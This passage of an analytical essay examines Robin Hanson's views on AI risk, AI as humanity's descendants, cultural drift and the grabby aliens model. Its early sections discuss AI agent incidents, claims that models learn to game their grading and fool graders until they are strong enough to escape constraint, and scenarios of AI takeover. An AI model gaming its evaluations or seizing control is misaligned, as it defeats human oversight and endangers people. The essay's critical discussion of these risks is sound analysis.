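The two incidents fit other parts of Hanson's view better. He told AI Impacts that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and here they did. Neither incident was a catastrophe, and neither shows that the agents wanted power for its own sake or that more safety research in 2022 would have stopped them.

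But trial and error depends on people being able to see their errors, which was hard in this case. MINT Research notes that the investigators reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data, and that the AI agents helping with the analysis left out evidence and were overconfident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

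In 2023 Hanson promised to work harder on controls once there were concrete, serious problems to manage. By that rule, it now seems time to do what Docker wanted. Yet Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that this was the wrong time for a new regulatory regime, because with AI "not much is going wrong at all". That interview is undated and may predate July. If he still holds that view, he needs to explain why these cases don't count.

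Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that companies reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If so, waiting for visible failures is dangerous, because the better a model gets at fooling its graders, the fewer failures they will see. It could look well behaved until it is strong enough that the grades no longer constrain it.

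The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that models game their grading, but much weaker evidence for Christiano's figure of three years. Hanson had already disagreed with Christiano in 2019, telling AI Impacts that research on people who act for others does not find smarter agents harder to control. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that this had not been his argument. But that research is about humans, who usually can't work out a way to cheat and share it with a thousand colleagues in an afternoon.

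### Less than 1%

In March 2023, Hanson told Hanania that the chance of a world-ending takeoff was under 1%. CSPI's description of that podcast episode, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, applies the figure to "something like" Yudkowsky's scenario. A month later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) put the chance at "much less than one percent". His most recent estimate seems to be from July 2024. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) reported that Hanson's estimate was still below 1%, while his own was about 50%.

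Hanson's estimate is so low because he thinks the disaster requires a series of unlikely things. A single technical advance would have to be very large, improve abilities across the board and stay secret within one project for a long time. The AI would also have to become an agent, its values would have to change radically as it grew, and its owners would have to miss the change despite heavy testing. If these six things were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%.

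But companies now build agents on purpose, so that condition no longer lowers the estimate much. Without it, the same calculation gives 3.1%. The conditions also aren't independent, since a project with a large secret lead could more easily hide other things. These points don't bring the estimate close to 50%, but they suggest that an estimate from 2023 needs revising.

Hanson's estimate covers only a sudden, violent AI takeover. But he told Info-Tech Research Group that AIs will eventually be more capable than everyone else and run the world, with the rest at their mercy, and he called this "a pretty robust prediction". He doesn't think a slow takeover would be a disaster.

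### AIs as descendants

Hanson barely touches on this second argument with Docker. He makes it most directly in a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he calls for letting our artificial descendants choose what they will become. He argues that evolution has made people wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent toward their descendants, even very different ones. People who fear AI, he says, think of it as an invading alien fleet, though human-level AIs don't exist yet and will exist only if people make them.

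Hanson means "descendant" literally. In his blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he calls it a technical term in the theory of natural selection. He told Info-Tech Research Group that a descendant is something in the future that arose from you and shares features with you because you caused it to. Genes are one way to pass features on. Humans added cultural evolution, in which people copy one another's behavior and can inherit habits from far more than two parents. An AI that learns from human writing would inherit features in much the same way.

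Hanson adds that values have always changed. Our ancestors from thousands of years ago would admire our technology, but they might refuse to call us their heirs because we have dropped their gods and many of their traditions. We still regard them as our ancestors, and he expects AIs to regard us the same way.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread by copying), accuses Hanson of a basic failure to draw distinctions. He certainly overlooks one. The instinct to indulge one's children evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and an AI carries none, so natural selection on genes gives nobody a reason to favor AIs over human children.

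A bigger problem is that Hanson's definition of a descendant is far too broad. An AI that learned from human writing and then killed everyone would still qualify, as would one that felt nothing and spent eternity gaming a scoring program. Hanson himself told Info-Tech Research Group that he wants the future to be full of beings about as happy, or with lives about as meaningful, as most humans have had, but descent doesn't guarantee this. He may think the condition is easy to meet, since he told Hanania that his computer has subjective experiences, but few people would want to stake the future on that view.

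It also matters how the replacement happens. If people freely had fewer children while AIs took over more of the work, nobody would have to die. A violent takeover would kill people who wanted to go on living, and their being related to their killers would not make up for that. Hanson concedes that it would be "pretty bad" if AIs killed off humans. His historical examples are not entirely reassuring. He says that when farmers moved into a region, about half of the resulting farmers were newcomers and half were locals who had taken up farming, and that early humans displaced perhaps 90% of their closest relatives.

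Hanson wants to keep the peace by having AIs share law, finance and government with people. He argues that nobody kills retired people and takes their savings because everyone else would wonder who was next. AIs that depended on the same property rights would have the same reason to leave humans alone. This is a good reason not to give AIs a separate legal system. But the fear of being next only deters those who resemble the victims. European settlers took land from native peoples for centuries while strictly protecting one another's property.

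### Cultural drift

Hanson now thinks humanity is in more danger from its own culture than from AI. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he explains that some habits can vary from person to person, while a whole society has to share others, such as its laws and moral rules. Shared habits improve mainly through competition between societies. A village with harmful customs used to shrink until its neighbors absorbed it. He believes four changes have broken this process.

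| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant villages | One or two hundred nations, with elites who share a single culture |
| What happens to a badly adapted culture | Famine, disease or war destroys it | Wealth and peace protect it |
| Time for the world economy to double | 1,000 years | 20 years |
| Attitude to cultural change | People avoid it | People admire those who cause it |

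The result is *cultural drift*, in which shared values change and nothing corrects them when they go wrong. His clearest evidence is falling birth rates in a time of peace and prosperity. He expects a smaller population to innovate less, which would also delay advanced AI. He thinks fast-growing, inward-looking groups such as the Amish could displace today's civilization within a few centuries. He says early Christians doubled in number every twenty years for three centuries, which is growth by a factor of about 33,000.

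Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that AIs could end the shortage of people if they were free to multiply, but that if they all inherited today's world culture, their culture would drift too. He would let them compete under capitalism with few restrictions. According to *When Culture Stops Evolving*, the notes to another interview, he favors futarchy for human societies, in which voters choose goals and prediction markets determine policies.

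Birth rates are falling, but one trend can't show that the whole process has broken, and Hanson admits that his other examples are less certain. He also worries much less about AIs with strange values than about the Amish. He tells listeners that they should be sad if their successors abandon democracy, gender equality and open inquiry, and should want the future to inherit from them. That is a good reason to care what values AIs have.

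Hanson's theory of drift weakens his reassurance that values have always changed. He argues that past changes turned out tolerably because there were many cultures, and the ones that went wrong died out. A single worldwide handover to AI would have no such check. It could also happen much faster than the decline he fears. A decline over centuries would leave plenty of time for the trial and error he recommends, which is a reason to worry about AI first.

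## Grabby aliens and whether humanity will spread into space

Hanson's AI forecasts cover centuries, but in the Future of Life Institute interview about aliens he looked a billion years ahead. He told Docker that the biggest choice humanity's descendants will make is probably whether to let anyone leave the solar system. He reached this view through a theory about aliens.

The theory divides civilizations into loud and quiet. Loud, or grabby, civilizations expand fast and last a long time. One might take apart its own sun, then the nearest thousand stars, and eventually rearrange its galaxy. All others are quiet, as humanity has been so far. Quiet aliens would be hard to see, so an empty sky is weak evidence about them. People should notice loud aliens, though, so any theory of them has to explain why nobody has.

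### Three parameters

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson assume that grabby civilizations start at random places and all expand at the same speed *s* until they meet. The chance that one has started in a given region by time *t* grows as *(t/k)^n*. They estimate the model's three unknowns, *n*, *k* and *s*, each from a different observation.

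The power *n* is the number of hard steps. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that life has to pass through several such steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance of completing it in a much shorter time *T* is about *T/a*. The chance of completing *n* steps one after another therefore grows as *T^n*. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 2^6 = 64 times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a cell typically needs six or seven mutations to turn cancerous.

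On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen within the habitable time *T*, each step and the time left over at the end have the same average length, *T/(n + 1)*, however difficult each step was. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which gives *n* = 5.4/1.1 − 1 ≈ 3.9. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear instead gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues settle on six and consider three to twelve plausible, while Hanson told Docker three to nine.

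Two durations from one planet are weak evidence. Carter at first inferred only one or two hard steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. He had raised the number by the time of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

Hanson and his colleagues estimate the constant *k* from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. If humanity ever becomes grabby, Hanson expects this to happen within ten million years, which is almost no time on a cosmic scale. They therefore treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations start. The estimate doesn't depend on whether humans actually expand into space, just as someone on a strange planet who can tell that she could jump 1.3 meters learns something about its gravity without jumping.

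The estimate of the speed *s* comes from the fact that people see no aliens in the sky. In the simulations, aliens already control a third to a half of the universe when a typical new civilization appears. If they expanded slowly, people would see their territories as spheres much wider than the full moon. If they expand quickly, they arrive soon after their light does. The table shows this delay for a civilization that starts a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

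| Speed of expansion | Light arrives after | Aliens arrive after | Time in which they are visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of lightspeed | 1 billion years | 10 billion years | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 1 billion years | 1.1 billion years | 0.1 billion years |

We see no aliens because of a selection effect. If fast aliens had started near enough for people to see them, they would probably have reached Earth already, and nobody would have evolved here to look for them.

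Hanson told Docker that expanding at roughly half the speed of light would be enough to hide grabby aliens from us. His own paper suggests that this speed is barely enough. In its simulation with six hard steps and that speed, at least three-quarters of new civilizations can already see another one, so a sky like ours would be unusual. The paper concludes that aliens expand at more than half the speed of light.

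With all three parameters set, the model gives about one grabby civilization per million galaxies. Humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly a billion years if they expanded into space, or in roughly two billion if they stayed at home. Martin's university, Durham, announced this in *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021), a title that makes the encounters sound much closer than they are in the model.

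### Why humans seem early

Hanson's evidence that these invisible aliens exist is how early humans appeared. The average star will last about five trillion years, a thousand times as long as Earth has existed. If its planets stay habitable throughout and life needs six hard steps, advanced life is 1,000^6 = 10^18 times as likely to appear there as on Earth. Nearly all civilizations should then appear trillions of years from now, around small, dim stars. Humans appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old, around an unusually short-lived star.

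The factor of 10^18 is an upper limit, because no probability can exceed one. If the chance of a civilization arising on a planet like Earth were one in a billion, the formula implies that a long-lived planet would be almost certain to produce one within about 5 × (10^9)^(1/6) ≈ 160 billion years. That is still more than ten times the present age of the universe, so the puzzle remains.

Hanson's solution is that civilizations have a deadline to appear. The calculation assumes that the universe stays empty for as long as life needs to develop, but if grabby civilizations are filling it up, they will leave no room for later ones. In that case, a civilization that sees an empty sky must have appeared early, as humanity did.

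### Could we simply be alone?

Docker asked why humans couldn't just be alone in the universe, which seemed to him the most straightforward explanation for an empty sky. Hanson agreed that they could be, but only if long-lived stars can't host advanced life and there were only one or two hard steps, and it's a fluke that there appear to have been six. He finds both assumptions unlikely.

Hanson may not need both. He and his colleagues calculate that if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, humans could be among roughly the earliest tenth of civilizations, even with six hard steps. That would be a mild coincidence and a poor reason to believe in aliens we cannot see. The case for a deadline is strong only if planets around small stars can support advanced life for a very long time.

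In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping asks why humans live so early and around such an untypical star. He rejects luck by a factor of about 1,600 and favors the explanation that small stars don't host observers like us. Hanson had already answered this kind of argument in a blog post, *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, where he says that planets covered in water are common and seem immune to most of the problems small stars cause. But a species that lives under water would have trouble making fire, and even more trouble building rockets.

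In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the other assumption, proposing that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, complex cells, animals and humans appeared late because Earth's environment couldn't support them sooner, and each followed fairly predictably once it could. They concede that the five most popular candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart, as Carter's model predicts, and they don't claim to have disproved the model.

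Without hard steps, the empty sky is harder to explain. Kipping takes a similar view of evolution and concludes that civilizations like ours almost never expand. Hanson replies that this would be very bad news for humanity's future, and that engineers' rough calculations already suggest interstellar travel is possible.

Kipping also complained that no experiment could disprove the existence of aliens who travel at nearly the speed of light. Yet *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), which he wrote with Geraint Lewis, notes that astronomers could in principle confirm the grabby aliens hypothesis by searching distant galaxies. Both points can be true, because a sighting would support Hanson's theory, but the theory predicts that there probably won't be one.

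### How to reason from one's own existence

People who agree about the astronomy can still disagree about aliens because they count observers differently. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all possible observers, which makes universes with more observers in your position more likely.

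Suppose there are two equally plausible universes. One contains a single civilization, which sees what we see. The other contains 1,000 civilizations, ten of which see what we see. The self-sampling assumption favors the first universe by a hundred to one, because only 1% of civilizations in the second see what we see. The self-indication assumption favors the second by ten to one.

Tristan Cook applied the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions to a more detailed model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He became almost certain that grabby civilizations exist under the self-indication assumption, but put the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe at about 85% under the self-sampling assumption. He thinks Hanson and colleagues used the self-sampling assumption without saying so, which means he failed to replicate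 their result with what he takes to be their method.

Cook's model can make humans typical either with a deadline or by ruling out life around long-lived stars, and his starting assumptions made the second option fairly plausible. Anyone certain that planets around those stars can support advanced life would reach Hanson's answer again. Astronomers could probably help this debate most by studying planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars.

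*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) drops hard steps. Its model includes only the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading technology, the speed at which that technology spreads, and the date when launches could begin. If the technology spread at a tenth of lightspeed and launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, launches from one galaxy in a million would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. At close to lightspeed, one in a billion would have been enough.

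Kipping then applies the self-indication assumption. If the launch rate is *λ*, the filled share of the universe is 1 − e^(−*bλ*), where *b* depends on speed and time. If observers also arise in proportion to *λ*, the number in empty regions is proportional to *λ*e^(−*bλ*). The assumption favors the launch rate that maximizes this number, which is where *bλ* = 1 and about 63% of the universe is full. Kipping, one of Hanson's main critics, thus gets close to Hanson's half-full universe without any hard steps. But the result depends on observers arising in proportion to launches, and if most civilizations choose to stay home, there could be many observers and very few launches.

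Aliens might also expand inconspicuously, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes. The paper notes that a search for galaxies glowing with waste heat found no obvious cases of a civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight. Hanson told Docker that he could be wrong about expanding aliens being easy to see. If he is, the empty sky no longer shows that aliens expand fast, and astronomers might find them by looking for faint circular borders.

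### A ban on leaving

The model doesn't give the chance that humanity will become grabby, which depends on how many quiet civilizations there are for each loud one. Hanson and colleagues calculate that this ratio would have to be more than ten thousand for even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, and more than ten million for one to be active there now, if each lasts a million years. A higher ratio would mean more civilizations near us but a smaller chance that we become grabby. Hanson told Docker that, on an optimistic view, one civilization in ten might become loud.

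Hanson is pessimistic about humanity mostly for political reasons. He said that for most of their history, people lived in bands of about thirty and settled important matters together around the campfire. Farming brought ten thousand years of war and competition. Over the last century, elites around the world have begun to talk and decide things together again, and people like it. He expects this to grow over the coming centuries into a world government that limits war, business competition and changes to human nature.

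Such a government could destroy any part of the solar system that broke its rules, but it couldn't reach colonies around other stars, and their inhabitants might come back to fight for the solar system. Hanson therefore expects it to ban interstellar colonization. In *Robin Hanson*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the decision whether to allow colonization as a choice between suppressing competition and letting it regain its full force.

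Hanson also expects this world government to rot. As programmers adapt large software systems to new needs, the parts become more dependent on one another and harder to change. Eventually the programmers throw the system away and start again. Hanson sees the same thing in the laws and agencies of the United States, which has one of the world's oldest governments. If a national government rots, its rivals may do better, but a world government would have no rivals. Hanson's best guess is that humanity will stay quiet and then die out, though he would prefer otherwise.

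Hanson is more persuasive about the motive for a ban than about the trend toward world government. He gave COVID as an example of world elites deciding together, but governments handled the pandemic very differently, from China's lockdowns to Sweden's light restrictions.

### One ship

Hanson says a single colony ship could end humanity's isolation if it reached another star and founded a colony. This strengthens Docker's point about cheap spaceships, and Hanson agreed that escape would become more likely if surveillance stayed as it is. But he expects surveillance and pressure to conform to become more effective too, while rot slows innovation. A colony ship would also be large and need a launcher, so the authorities would have plenty of warning.

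A ban would be hard to maintain for long enough. For humanity to have even odds of staying quiet for a billion years, the chance of an escape would have to be below about 0.7 in a billion each year. For the same odds over only ten thousand years, a yearly chance of one in 15,000 would be low enough. A quiet future is therefore believable mainly if it is short. That fits Hanson's guess, but he never told Docker what would kill everyone.

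Rot could also weaken the ban. Hanson thinks rot would add rules and obstacles, and no doubt it would for a while. But old software eventually fails, and a government that decayed badly enough might likewise lose the ability to stop a launch.

Escaping might not take a big ship either. Kipping thinks probes that travel at a tenth of lightspeed may be only decades away, and his model covers machines that copy themselves, which would be much harder to police. Cook adds that an AI that destroyed its makers could become grabby itself, so even human extinction might not keep the solar system quiet.

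However, one escape may not be enough to make humanity grabby. In the simulations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), many colonizing civilizations stagnated or died out after taking a small part of their galaxy, and even some that spread quickly left large pockets empty. This weakens Docker's point, but a single escape would still mean that a government trying to prevent any independent colony had failed.

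Hanson's main example of a world that refuses a technology is again nuclear power. He told Docker that regulators had prevented "anyone from using it". That is an exaggeration, since France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and China is still building reactors. Regulation has held nuclear power back in many places, but slowing a technology in most countries is much easier than stopping it in all of them. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to spreading into space, because a single defector matters in both cases. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite governments' strong efforts to stop their spread.

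Aliens could be another reason to stay at home. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that natural selection on a cosmic scale may eliminate species that advertise themselves, and that intelligent species might sensibly choose to hide. Hiding wouldn't help much in Hanson's model, though, since grabby aliens take the space whether or not they know anyone lives there.

### A million galaxies for a billion years

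Docker suggested that humanity's survival would matter less if the universe were already full of civilizations. Hanson agreed that this would limit the stakes, but said humanity's choice between being quiet and being loud would still determine what happens to the nearest million galaxies for the next billion years.

Those figures come from his model, so they are as uncertain as the aliens' existence. If Cook's 85% is right and nobody else is out there, far more is at stake, because any space that humanity leaves empty will stay empty. Either way, there is no hurry, since Cook calculates that setting off a century later, at half the speed of light, would reduce the volume humanity could reach by about 0.0000019%. A temporary ban would therefore lose very little, but Hanson fears a ban that nobody could lift.

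He also thinks that by the time grabby civilizations meet, each will have learned all the basic technology there is, so they will mainly be curious about how the others are organized. They might then spend a hundred billion years in contact, copying what they admire in one another. Humanity could leave cultural descendants well outside its own territory if it had something that others thought worth copying.

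Docker asked whether ideas like admiration would still make sense in a billion years. Hanson answered that selection and reproduction are among the most robust concepts in biology and social science, much as space and time are in physics, so he expects them to last. But he also says expansion would begin with wars and fierce competition that change humanity's descendants. Whatever the aliens eventually copied might reflect very little of what people value now.
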